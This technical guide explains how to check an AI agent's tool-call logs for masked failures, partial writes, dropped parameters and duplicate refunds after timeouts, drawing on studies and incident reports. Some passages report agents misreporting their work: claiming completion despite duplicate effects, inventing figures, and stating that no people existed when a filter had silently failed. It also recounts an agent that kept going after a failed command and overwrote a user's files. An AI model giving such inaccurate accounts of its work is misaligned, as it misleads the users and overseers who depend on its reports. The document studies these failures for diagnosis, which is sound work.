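A client can also make a successful tool call look like a failure. If a tool publishes an output schema, which describes the data it will return, MCP requires the server to send data in that form in the `structuredContent` field and recommends that clients check it.

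Zuplo's gateway has one setting that publishes the schema for structured data and another that sends the data. If a developer turns on only the first, the server sends plain text that doesn't match the schema. A client that follows the standard rejects the result, and the agent may see only "Tool call failed: 500". The gateway's log still shows a 200 for the service behind the tool, because that service completed its work.

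For a weather forecast this is a nuisance, but for a refund it creates the same risk of paying twice as a timeout does. Clients expect structured data from successful results, and the TypeScript library skips the schema check when `isError` is true. So a tool with this fault can report its real failures correctly while its successes turn into errors.

Wrongly formatted data can also lead a client to reject a result. Owotogbe and colleagues found a bug report in which this happened because some required fields were missing and a date was in the wrong format.

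A reviewer can spot this problem when every call to a tool fails in the harness log while the service behind it keeps logging 200s. Zuplo's debug log confirms the diagnosis if the tool's entry has `hasOutputSchema: true` and `includeStructuredContent: false`. A bad argument also produces an HTTP 200 and an error for the agent, but the gateway never contacts the service. If the service's log has no request, then the call changed nothing. If it has a request and a 200, the reviewer should assume the call made the change until a state check shows otherwise.

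### Two studies of faults in MCP servers

Two 2026 studies of bugs that developers reported in MCP servers both found problems with result handling. Neither measured how often a response is false.

Owotogbe and colleagues selected the 200 code repositories with the most fault reports from 473 that were actively maintained. They filtered the reports for terms related to MCP and read 2,016 discussion threads by hand, which left 833 confirmed faults from at most 177 repositories. Two of the researchers sorted these into 27 kinds. Faults in tools were the largest group, with 192 threads (23%).

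The researchers then surveyed 55 of the roughly 1,200 developers they had invited. Of the 55, 67% had come across faults in "tool result propagation", which arise after a tool has run but before its result correctly reaches the client or model. This category includes missing and badly structured results as well as success responses for failed tools, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for them. Just over half of the ratings for the category were "major" or "critical".

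The abstract reports that respondents had met an average of 20 of the 27 kinds of fault, but the average in the results is 44%, which is about 12 of 27. The survey covered 45 items, and 44% of 45 is about 20, so the abstract's 20 may be out of 45 rather than 27.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used 279 repositories built with MCP's Python library. A language model picked out the bug reports among 8,304 closed issues, and software grouped them by topic. The researchers narrowed these to 407 reports that concerned MCP, which two researchers labelled by hand. In their survey of practitioners, which had 41 valid responses, the most commonly encountered fault was "tool response handling", at 66.67%. Since 66.67% of 41 isn't a whole number, some respondents probably skipped the question.

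This category is broad too. Of its 18 GitHub issues, seven concerned the size of responses, seven concerned their format, and only three concerned unclear or badly handled errors. A separate group of five issues is closer to a false success, because the tool logged an operation as successful when it didn't have the intended effect.

The count of eight issues out of 407 may understate how often failures are masked, because a masked failure enters a bug tracker only after somebody notices it. The surveys avoid part of this problem by asking developers directly, but they asked only whether developers had ever met a fault, not how often. The studies do show that masking occurs in ordinary, maintained software. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that tests for these servers should check the content of responses and the state of the session, since many faults produce valid messages.

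### An order for reading one log entry

The reviewer can work from the outside in:

1. Find out which program wrote the status. If the harness raised a timeout itself, the server hasn't reported anything, and the outcome is ambiguous.
2. Check the HTTP status, if there is one. A 401 from the tool server usually means that the tool didn't run. A 504 from a relay leaves that open. After a 200, keep reading.
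3. See whether the message contains an `error` or a `result`. An unknown tool can't have changed anything, but a server error might have come after a change.
4. Read `resultType`. If it is "input_required", look for the later call that supplied the input. Long-running tasks have status values of their own.
5. Read `isError`. If it is true, ask what the tool could have changed before it failed. If it is false or missing, the server may still have described a failure in the text.
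6. Read the text and data next to the original request. Look for error phrases, empty or null values, and details that only the target could have known.
7. Compare the entry with the tool's other calls and with the gateway's copy. An unusual duration may point to a hidden retry, and a 200 at the gateway beside an error in the harness may point to a rejected success.

The reviewer finds no sign of a problem with the billing job's batch price update at the first five steps. At the sixth, the reviewer finds only the word "Success", with no count of the rows that changed.

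## Check success responses for partial and ignored changes

A tool can return a response with no error, such as the "Success" for the price update, after applying only part of a change or ignoring it. The response can also be accurate but omit another effect of the action.

### Mixed results under one status

A batch request can have hundreds of outcomes, but the HTTP reply has only one status. Services often return 200 for the whole request and list the failures in the body, so a wrapper that checks only the status reports success for every item in the batch.

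Elasticsearch, a search engine that also stores documents, accepts many creations, updates and deletions in one bulk request. Elastic's *Bulk index or delete documents* gives an example with one creation and two updates to documents that don't exist. The reply has status 200, but its body has an `errors` field set to true, a status of 201 for the creation, and a status of 404 for each update.

The `errors` field is a better guide than the HTTP status, but it can also mislead. In another of Elastic's examples, `errors` is false even though one item, a deletion, has the status 404 and the result "not_found". Elasticsearch doesn't count deleting a missing document as an error, so `errors` can still be false when an agent sends the wrong document ID.

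Elastic's *Failure store* describes an optional feature that makes a rejected document look even more like a success. It applies to data streams, which are collections for records such as logs and events, and it is off by default. When it is on, Elasticsearch puts a document it can't process into a separate store instead of returning an error. In the example, a document has text in a field meant for whole numbers. The reply has HTTP status 200, `errors` is false, and the item has status 201 and the result "created". The rejection shows in the field `"failure_store": "used"` and in an index name that begins with `.fs-` instead of the accepted document's `.ds-`. An ordinary search of the data stream won't find the rejected document.

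DynamoDB, a database from AWS, handles partial failure by returning the unfinished work. According to AWS's *batch-write-item*, one request can contain up to 25 writes or deletions. Each either happens completely or not at all, but some can succeed while others fail. Items that the database couldn't write, for example because it was overloaded, come back in a list called `UnprocessedItems`, and the caller is supposed to resend them until the list is empty. Writing 500 customer records takes at least 20 requests, each with its own list to check. Apache Beam, a framework for processing large amounts of data, once failed to handle the unprocessed items, and users lost data until the developers fixed the bug.

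Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, can delete up to 1,000 files in one request. The *DeleteObjects* documentation includes an example in which the caller asks to delete two files but has permission to delete only one. The reply is 200 OK, with one file under `Deleted` and the other under `Error`. S3 also has a quiet mode that lists only errors, so the response body contains no file names if every deletion succeeds. A reviewer who finds an empty result in the log can't tell whether the deletion worked or a wrapper discarded the list of errors.

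Even a single operation can fail and still return a 200 status. AWS's *CopyObject* explains that if an error occurs while S3 is copying a file, it arrives inside a 200 OK response, so the caller has to read the whole body. AWS's own libraries detect the error and raise an exception, but a wrapper that sends plain HTTP requests has to check for it. AWS's *Why do I get a 200 response with "InternalError" or "SlowDown"* gives the same warning about the last step of a multipart upload. Its sample error message contains both "Status Code: 200" and "Error Code: InternalError".

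A reviewer needs the documentation for the service behind the tool. If the tool writes to S3, for instance, it helps to know whether the tool uses AWS's library.

### Three rejected prices

Suppose that the billing agent's price update goes to a pricing service, and that three of the 500 customers have contracts that fix their price. The service changes the other 497 and replies with HTTP status 200:

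```json
{"changed": 497,
 "rejected": [
   {"customer": "C-0112", "reason": "price fixed by contract"},
   {"customer": "C-0287", "reason": "price fixed by contract"},
   {"customer": "C-0431", "reason": "price fixed by contract"}]}
```

The tool's wrapper is three lines of Python:

```python
reply = requests.post(url, json=changes)
reply.raise_for_status()
return "Success"
```

The second line raises an exception if the status is 400 or higher. The status here is 200, so the wrapper discards the body and returns one word. The agent then emails all 500 customers, and three of them get notice of a price they won't be charged.

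A developer can lose the details of partial failures while trying to stop an exception. In *Documents failing to index with helpers.bulk*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a developer's bulk upload raised an exception when some documents failed. Changing two settings stopped the exception, but the function then returned only two totals, without the reason for each failure. If this had been an agent's tool, the log would have contained those totals instead of a detailed error.

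Totals are still useful, because they should add up. If s is the number of changes sent, c the number made, r the number rejected and n the number that needed no change, then the number unaccounted for is

u = s − c − r − n

If a log gives only s = 500 and c = 497, then u = 3. Those three may be failures or customers who already had the new price. Databases differ in whether their counts include rows that already had the new value. MySQL, for example, reports how many rows an update matched and how many it changed, and a wrapper might pass on either number. The billing log gives only s, so u could be anything from 0 to 500.

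A bare "Success" is less convincing for a large batch. If each row has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about four in ten batches of 500 would contain at least one failure.

Spot checks are poor at finding a few bad rows. If the reviewer looks up 20 of the 500 customers at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the three is

1 − (480 × 479 × 478) / (500 × 499 × 498) ≈ 0.12

and reaching 95% would take 316 customers. A single query for customers whose price differs from the intended one finds all three.

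### Parameters that a server ignores

A server can also process every item but make only part of the change the agent wanted to each one. In *How a subtle MCP server bug almost cost me $230 a month*, published on AWS's community page, Traub describes an agent he built to sort tasks in a project management tool. The agent called `update_task` with a `custom_fields` parameter. The call returned success, but the custom fields hadn't changed. The agent tried a different format, then tried again, and both calls returned success without changing the fields.

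The agent next checked its permissions and found that it could make the change by calling the service directly, without the MCP server. It eventually found that another tool on the same server, `create_batch_request`, could update custom fields. `update_task` didn't list `custom_fields` in its schema, the published description of its parameters. The tool accepted the parameter anyway, dropped it, applied the rest of the update and reported success.

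Traub found 16 of these failed attempts in his logs, across seven tasks. The failure recurred because each new run of the agent started without knowing about the problem. He estimates that each attempt used about 93,000 tokens, which cost $0.47. The $230 in the title is a projection for one person with ten such tasks a day. The account comes from one developer and doesn't name the tool, but it's unusually informative about how a silent drop appears in a log. The agent makes several calls to one tool for the same task, all of which return success, rearranging the arguments each time, and then switches to another tool. That pattern appeared only because the agent looked at the task again after each update. If it had trusted the first response, the log would show only one successful call.

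MCP tools describe their parameters with JSON Schema, which allows extra fields unless the schema forbids them. Zod, a common TypeScript library for checking data, removes unknown fields by default, so the tool's code may never receive them. If the billing agent tried to relabel the support ticket by sending `label` to a tool that expects `tags`, the server could drop the label, find nothing else to change, and return "Success".

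The reviewer can check for ignored arguments by comparing the names of the arguments in each logged call with the tool's schema. The schema may be in the saved model requests, since the model needs it to make the call. If an argument isn't in the schema, the reviewer should assume that the server ignored it until there is evidence that it didn't.

### Three calls that expose a dropped filter

*SilentProbe*, published in September 2026, tested how often commercial APIs ignore or misread part of a request. It opens with searches of a people database in which only the company size changes:

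| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

The service's format for a range of 51 to 200 employees uses a comma. When the researchers used a hyphen instead, they got the same number of records as with no size filter, so the server had discarded the filter. Every call returned HTTP 200 and no error. Anyone who saw only the response to the hyphenated query would have had a well-formed result with a record count more than five times too large.

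The researchers turned this comparison into a general test. For each parameter, they made a base call without it (C), then repeated the same call with a valid value (A) and with an altered value (B), such as a synonym, a misspelling or a hyphen in place of a comma. They reduced each response to a signature, sig, consisting of the number of results and the identities of the first five rows.

| What happened | Verdict |
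|---|---|
| The platform or the vendor rejected B | Honest error |
| sig(B) = sig(A) | The server understood the altered value |
| B was empty and A was not | Silent empty result |
| sig(B) = sig(C) | Silent drop |
| Anything else | The server read the value as something different |

The test works only if A and C differ, because if a valid value doesn't visibly change the results, there is no way to tell whether the server used it. The researchers also made the base call twice because live data can change between calls. In one case, a count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042. They repeated every rejected call too, since one vendor returned its bad-request error when it was busy.

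A reviewer can use the same method for queries. Suppose the billing agent asked for customers on the "Pro" plan and got 500. Running the query again without the plan filter can show whether the filter did anything. But if the tool never returns more than 500 records, both queries will return 500 even if the filter works. It is safer to compare which customers each query returned, or to ask for a total if the service provides one. If the filter was dropped, the agent would have raised prices for customers on other plans, and each later response could still be true.

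### Written rules and enforced rules

In *SilentProbe*, the form in which a service publishes its rules predicts these failures. Software can check a request against rules in a schema, such as a list of allowed values, a format or a numeric limit. A rule in the description, such as a sentence about which job titles the service accepts, works only if the caller reads and follows it.

The researchers first audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions, without calling the APIs. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and 15.2% had any rule that software could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one rule appeared in the text but not in the schema. Of the parameters, 29.4% had no description.

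They then tested live services through Monid, a platform that gives callers access to many vendors' APIs. They began with 135 parameters, excluded 42 whose valid value had no visible effect and 22 for which their own "valid" value failed, and kept 71. The final count was 219 altered values across 27 vendors. In 47 cases the server understood the alteration. The rest divided sharply:

| Form of the rule | Honest errors | Silent failures |
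|---|---|---|
| Software could check it | 111 of 111 | 0 of 111 |
| Only in the description | 17 of 61 | 44 of 61 |

The perfect score in the first row is good evidence that checking requests against a schema works, but it doesn't show much about how the vendors would have handled the same bad values. Monid checks each request against the published schema before passing it on, and it produced 110 of the 111 honest errors itself, so the vendors never received those requests. If an agent calls a vendor directly and nothing checks the request against the schema on the way, a list of allowed values may not offer any protection. The reviewer therefore benefits from knowing whether a gateway, harness or server enforced the schema on the day of the session.

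Monid's errors were also easier to act on because they included the parameter's name and its allowed values. The 14 rejections from vendors all read "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

The totals in the paper's appendix, which breaks the results down by vendor, differ somewhat from the main count. They come to 64 silent failures and, on rules that software could check, 122 honest errors. The appendix may include calls to unstable services that the researchers removed from the main count. In both counts, there were no silent failures on rules that software could check.

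A footnote describes the test closest to Traub's experience. The researchers sent five services a parameter that their schemas didn't contain. One service rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results.

### What twelve models did with the same services

To find out whether agents run into this problem, the researchers gave twelve models from eight families ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies. One service filtered people by department, but its description gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. In all 88 scored attempts, the models sent a term the service didn't recognize. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed every accepted value, the models sent unrecognized values in 9 of 178 attempts. When the researchers moved the list of departments into the schema, department failures fell to 0 of 89.

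They also let the models continue to a final answer. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with a response containing no rows. In 11 of those (12%), the model tried another value first but found no one. One model searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service filed those people under `it`.

A separate model judged the answers. In 41% of the runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. In 12%, it made up a figure; one model, for example, reported that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Most answers included some caution. When the service returned real rows, the models didn't claim that people were missing, which suggests that the empty responses caused the false claims.

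The zero recovery rate doesn't show that current agents can't recover, because several of the models, including Llama 3.3, were old by September 2026 and the runs stopped after four turns. A stronger agent with more time might search without the filter, see which departments the records contain, and correct its request. The 88 failures in 88 attempts are harder to dismiss, because even a skilled agent can't know a vendor's private vocabulary on the first call.

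Dropping the filter can also lead to a wrong answer. After getting no results for "engineering", one model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 rows covering everyone. If an agent reports such a total as the number of engineers, the agent itself has caused a silent drop. This is easy to find in a log because the filter appears in one call's arguments and is missing from the next.

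The researchers' method missed another kind of failure. A car-sales service described its condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got 21 rows of plausible cars. The service answered the request correctly, but the request was broader than the user's. A reviewer can find this failure by comparing the arguments with the user's instruction, if the log kept the instruction, but not by comparing responses with each other.

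### Reads and writes

*SilentProbe* made only read-only calls costing two cents or less. It tested services available through Monid, not a random sample, so 44 of 61 isn't the silent failure rate for APIs in general. The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid. They point out that the audit of public API descriptions doesn't depend on the platform and that the results are unflattering to the platform's vendors, but the finding that a checking layer prevents silent failures favours a company that sells one.

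Some choices make the count too low. The researchers excluded 42 parameters for having no visible effect, but the server may always ignore some of them.

Applying the results to writes such as updates, refunds or emails is an inference. Similar behaviour is plausible because the same schemas and parsing code often handle both reads and writes, and Traub's tool dropped part of a write. But developers may check writes more strictly, and many databases reject invalid values, so the 72% is not an estimate for writes.

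The test also needs to be adapted for write operations, because a reviewer can't send three versions of a refund to see what happens. With a harmless tool and a test record, the reviewer can send an update with the suspect parameter, then read the record to see whether that field changed. For the support ticket, the reviewer would relabel a dummy ticket using the same argument names that the agent used.

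### True responses that leave out an effect

An accurate response can still mislead a reviewer if the action did more than the response mentions, or something slightly different.

AWS warns that DynamoDB's batch write operation can't update an item. Writing to an existing item replaces the whole item, which only appears to have been updated. Suppose the billing agent sends each customer's number and new price this way. All 500 writes succeed and a check of the prices would pass, but the customers' names and addresses are gone.

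S3 has several such cases. Copying a file doesn't copy its access settings, and AWS makes the copy private by default. An agent could copy a public price list to a new address, get an accurate success response, and email customers a link that many of them can't open. S3 also reports a missing file as deleted, so a misspelled file name produces the same response as a real deletion. According to AWS, if the storage area keeps old versions, an ordinary deletion leaves them all in place and adds a marker that hides the file. If a customer had asked the company to erase their data, the data would still be there. Deleting the marker later makes the file reappear, but the response still lists the file under `Deleted`.

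In July 2025, a response of this kind may have contributed to the loss of a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot, he asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. He then couldn't find the folder, and the agent couldn't find the files. Only the last file survived, because each move had overwritten the previously moved file.

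According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder had failed, and the agent continued as if the folder existed. That would explain the loss. When the destination of a move isn't an existing folder, the Windows command line can treat the destination as a new name for the file. The first file gets that name, the second file replaces it, and so on. Each command does move a file, so a message confirming the move is true, but it omits any file the move overwrote.

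The cause isn't certain. The agent wrote that the folder command "likely failed silently", but this was a guess after the event. Gupta cautioned that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had used AI to help write the analysis, as quoted in a discussion of the case on frontpage, a copy of Hacker News. It's also unclear from the accounts whether the first command returned an error that the agent overlooked. If it did, the agent made the mistake, and a reviewer could find it by reading that one response.

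If events happened as reported, the log would contain a useful clue in either case. Moving ten files into a folder should leave ten files in that folder. A directory listing after the first move would have shown a file with the folder's name, and the agent could have stopped there without losing anything. When a reviewer finds several moves or copies to the same destination, it's worth looking for a response that shows the destination existed beforehand.

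### Comparisons that a log allows

A reviewer with both the request and the response can make several comparisons without access to the target:

| Compare | A mismatch can reveal | A match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items sent and number changed | A partial write | Whether the right items changed |
| Identifiers sent and identifiers returned | Which items failed, or extra items that changed | Whether each item has the right values |
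| Fields sent and fields returned | A dropped or altered field | Whether the server read the values from the target or copied them from the request |
| Argument names and the tool's schema | Arguments that the server may ignore | Whether the server uses the arguments in its schema |
| Arguments and the user's instruction | A weakened or mistaken request | Whether the server carried it out |

A returned field doesn't prove that the change was made. If the ticket tool responds with `"label": "billing"`, the server may have read the ticket after changing it, or it may have copied the label from the agent's request. A value that only the target could supply is better evidence. For example, Elasticsearch raises a document's version number each time the document changes, so if the number is higher than in the last logged read, someone has written to the document.

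Even then, the version number applies to the whole document, so it also goes up when a server drops one field and saves the others. In Traub's case, a version number could have gone up after every failed attempt if the same call changed another field. The reviewer needs to see the field that the agent was asked to change, preferably in a separate read later in the log.

These comparisons miss some problems. If a response lists only successes, the reviewer can tell what the server skipped only if the request is complete enough to count the items in it. Effects on records that nobody mentioned, such as the overwritten files, appear only if a later call happens to read them. When the wrapper reduces everything to one word, as with the price update and the support ticket, the reviewer has no count, identifier or field to compare. The pricing service's own log may still hold the missing evidence,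 since it should contain the reply with the three rejected customers.

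## Settle what happened after a timeout or a lost response

The $2,000 refund timed out, so the reviewer has no status to decode and no text to compare with the request. They have to find out whether the customer got the money and, if anyone retried the refund, whether the customer got it twice.

### One error, one success, and up to two refunds

A timeout leaves the same log entry whatever caused it. The request may never have reached the payment provider. The provider may have received it and crashed before making the refund, or it may still have been working when the harness stopped waiting. It may also have made the refund and then failed to deliver the reply.

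Suppose the agent takes the timeout for a failure and sends the refund again without checking (a blind retry), and this time the tool returns "success". The log looks like a failed attempt followed by a good one, but the customer could have received nothing, $2,000 or $4,000:

| Refunds made | The attempt that timed out | The attempt that returned "success" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request got lost | The provider refused, and a wrapper hid the refusal |
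| 1 | The request got lost | The provider made the refund |
| 1 | The provider made the refund, but the reply got lost | The provider recognized the repeat and returned the earlier result |
| 2 | The provider made the refund, but the reply got lost | The provider made another refund |

The network can't prevent the double payment. It can discard duplicates that it created itself, but Saltzer and colleagues point out that when an application resends a request, it looks like a new message to the network. Only the application can recognize it as a duplicate.

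The size of the original purchase limits the damage. According to *Create a refund*, a reference page from the payment company Stripe, a business can refund a charge in parts until nothing is left, and a request for more than the remainder raises an error. Both refunds could go through if the customer had paid $5,000, but the second would fail if the customer had paid $2,000.

### A test of checking before retrying

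An agent can avoid some duplicates by looking for the refund before sending it again. In August 2026 Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that does this. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits briefly and checks a postcondition, a testable statement of what must be true of the system if the action worked. It reports success if the postcondition holds. Otherwise it sends the action again with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server carry out a repeated request only once.

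The test used a simulated environment and two tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record as recorded. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed visibility of changes, partial writes and conflicts with other edits. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low fault level and 35% at the high level. All 300 runs used one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method.

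| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the drop in duplicates from 72% to 20% is too large to attribute to chance. With 25 runs, the 95% intervals are about 52% to 86% and 9% to 39%, which do not overlap. The evidence is weaker for the customer task at the other two levels, where the p-values for duplicates are 0.0502 and 0.0622. Both are just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting.

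The result also doesn't show how much the wrapper would help an agent that uses its own judgement, because the baseline agent's prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, put a version of the wrapper's checking step around four newer models whose instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. For the three stronger models, which already checked before they retried, the share of faulty episodes in which every effect happened exactly once changed by at most one percentage point. For the weakest, it rose from 59% to 62%.

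Mansoor and colleagues wrote each postcondition by hand. The one for the customer task requires an active status and an activation date but doesn't check the number of messages, so the wrapper could score 100% success at the high fault level even though a fifth of its runs contained duplicates. A reviewer who checks only that "the customer has a refund" would make the same mistake, since the statement is also true of a customer who received $4,000.

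In a separate test on the customer task, the researchers kept the check but removed the retry. This version succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying, and 58% and 42% for the baseline. The gap between the two checking versions may be noise, but it could also arise because a retry, though it can repair a real failure, can create a duplicate when the check missed an effect that was already there.

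The published algorithm accepts any response marked as a success without checking the postcondition, so it repairs ambiguous outcomes but not false successes. It would have accepted the price update's "Success" even though three prices were unchanged. If the check stays inconclusive until the attempts run out, the algorithm returns "failure", even though the action may have worked. With the experiment's limit of one retry, the algorithm as written also returns "failure" after every retry, because the loop ends before it reads the new response. The code used in the experiment may differ, and the experiment measured success from the simulated system, not from this return value. But a logged "failure" from a wrapper built this way can mean that the outcome is unknown.

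### Requests that are still in flight

Checking for the effect before retrying works only if the effect is already visible. If the original refund request is still in transit or waiting in a queue, the agent finds no refund, sends a second request, and both go through.

Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and recorded every effect in a hidden ledger. When the service had acted and only the reply was missing, six frontier models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the models did so in 56%.

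Li also proved that no amount of checking can close this gap by itself. Suppose a refund times out at time t₀, the service doesn't accept keys, and reads can lag behind writes by up to λ. Consider two cases:

- The request got lost and will never take effect. An agent that always finishes the job within some time T must send the refund again by t₀ + T.
- The request is stuck and will take effect at t₀ + δ, where δ is larger than T + λ. Until then, every read gives the same answer as in the other case. The agent therefore sends the refund again here too, and the customer gets two.

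If a request can stay in flight for no longer than a known limit Δ, the agent can solve the problem by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ and then checking. With the fixed 90-second delay, a wrapper that assumed a limit of 120 seconds reached 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour gave only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. Few services publish such a limit. A reviewer who checks the next morning has usually waited longer than any agent would, so a missing refund is much better evidence that the request did not go through than it was a minute after the timeout.

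Being able to check sometimes made agents less careful. When repeating a write would have a second effect, the frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes they could look up afterwards. They duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't look up, because they usually asked a human operator instead. The operator in the simulation always knew the answer, but a real one may not.

Li's simulation also included a fault with no timeout. The network delivered one request twice, and the service acted on both copies unless something prevented it, but the agent received a single success. The frontier models ended with duplicates in 74% of these episodes. As with a hidden retry, their logs would contain only one call and one "success".

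The agent's own report is little help. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with duplicates in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

### What a server must do with a key

An idempotency key handles lost requests, lost replies and late requests in the same way. The client chooses a unique value for the refund and sends it with every attempt. The server records the value and makes the refund at most once, whichever copy arrives first.

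Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out what the server should do:

| What arrives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Carry out the request |
| A known key, after the original finished | Return a response consistent with the completed request |
| A known key, while the original is still running | Return error 409 |
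| A known key with different request data | Return error 422 |

The server can store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum, to detect changed data. It also has to publish its rules for keys, including when they expire. The draft was still a working document in October 2026, and payment companies follow their own versions of the idea.

Keys work well when agents can use them. In Li's simulation, letting every repeatable write accept a key, with no other change, cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the faulty episodes. In the 432 cases where an agent repeated a late request with its original key, there were no duplicates.

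### Where keys fail

A key prevents duplicates only if every attempt uses the same one. In two of Li's cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, so adding one to the retry couldn't have prevented a duplicate, and 68% of these cases ended in duplicates.

Software can change the key without the agent's involvement. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that its libraries can create keys for their own automatic retries, but an application that retries across separate calls has to store a key and supply it each time. If the billing agent calls its refund tool twice and the tool lets the library create the keys, the calls will probably carry different keys, and Stripe would then treat them as two refunds.

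Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the data and a time bucket:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The wrapper keeps k for its own retry, but if the agent makes a fresh call later, the time bucket may have changed. With 60-second buckets, a second call 45 seconds after the first falls into a new bucket three times in four. Longer buckets create the opposite problem, because two identical refunds the company intended would share a key, and the server would make only one.

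Models can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out call, its original key and a full explanation of the rules. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions and the invalid one in 11, and left the rest unresolved. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", it used the correct key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes under either label. The tasks were synthetic and the models answered with reasoning turned off, so these results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real work, but they are a good reason to compare the keys in a log character by character.

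Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and reusing the key after that can start a new refund. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024) lists an expiry time of 24 hours for live payments but 120 seconds for the test environment, so a delayed retry that creates a duplicate in testing might be harmless in production.

Some servers ignore the key. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume, without prior knowledge, that a server will respect it. An MCP tool that drops unknown arguments, as the task tool in Traub's account did, could drop `idempotency_key` and still return success. The log would then show two attempts with matching keys, but the key would not have protected against a duplicate. The reviewer needs the service's documentation, or a test with a harmless record, to know whether the key had any effect.

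A server that supports idempotency keys can still return a confusing answer. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of Stripe's API saves the first response for each key once it has begun the work, even if that response is a 500 error, and returns it to later attempts. Stripe advises treating a 500 as indeterminate because the operation may have had effects. Five attempts at a refund with one key can therefore return five identical errors even though one refund was made. Stripe marks repeated responses with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, which shows that the last four errors are copies of the first. Version 2 of the API instead tries to complete failed work on a retry and returns an updated response.

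### From attempts to effects

The reviewer can now work through the log one operation at a time:

1. Group every attempt at the same operation. For a refund, match the customer, the charge and the amount, since the agent may have changed the wording or switched tools. Include earlier runs of the agent, scripts, and staff who may have stepped in after seeing the error.
2. Compare the keys and the request data. Attempts share protection only if both match, the key was present from the start, it hadn't expired, and the server honours keys. Keys often travel in HTTP headers that the log doesn't keep. If the keys are missing, treat the attempts as unprotected.
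3. Count the effects in the target system, not the calls in the log. For the refund, list all refunds on the charge with their identifiers, amounts and creation times. Two identifiers mean two refunds. If both responses contain the same identifier, there was one.
4. Match each effect to an attempt where possible. A refund created before the retry went out can't have come from the retry. Stripe recommends storing a local identifier with each new object, which makes the match easier.
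5. If nothing settles the outcome, record it as unknown, with the possible range.

The log alone can often supply that range. Let s be the number of attempts that definitely took effect, and u the number whose outcome is unknown. Without a shared key, and if no request arrived twice, the number of effects E satisfies

s ≤ E ≤ s + u

If an agent's log shows one confirmed refund and one request that timed out, the agent issued either one or two refunds. If the reported success is also unconfirmed, the range is zero to two. If both requests used the same idempotency key and the server honours it, the agent issued at most one refund.

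A refund in the provider's ledger proves that at least one attempt worked, but an empty ledger proves that none did only if every request has ended and the ledger is up to date. Otherwise, a refund may still appear, and the outcome is unknown.

The reviewer may also have to judge whether the agent was right to retry, which is a separate question from how many refunds resulted. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence is consistent only with the original request having ended without any effect. An agent that breaks this rule by retrying blindly will still pay the customer only once if the original request was lost, but it would pay twice if only the reply was lost. A reviewer who counts only duplicate refunds would miss the bad decision in the first case, and the agent could go on making it.

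Someone who wants to complete the refund after the review must decide, as the agent did, whether to retry it. For version 1 of its API, Stripe allows a retry with the original key and data within 24 hours of the first attempt. After that, it advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until someone has checked the refund, the request history and the event notifications. If those don't show whether the refund went through, the company should contact Stripe before paying again.

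The billing log contains one refund attempt, a timeout, and no key. Until the reviewer sees the payment provider's records, the entry should read "unknown, $0 or $2,000", with a note that a hidden retry could have raised the total to $4,000.

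## Follow accepted requests until they take effect

The third call in the billing job, which sent 500 notices, returned "Accepted". The reviewer can take this as evidence that the mail provider received the request, but no customer need have received a notice by then. "Success", "OK" and "sent" can each stand for any of four moments:

| Moment | The 500 notices | A new version of a website |
|---|---|---|
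| Request accepted | The mail provider puts the notices in its queue | The hosting platform stores the request |
| Work started | The provider contacts the first customer's mail server | The first machine downloads the new version |
| Work finished | Every customer's mail server has taken or refused its notice | Every machine runs the new version |
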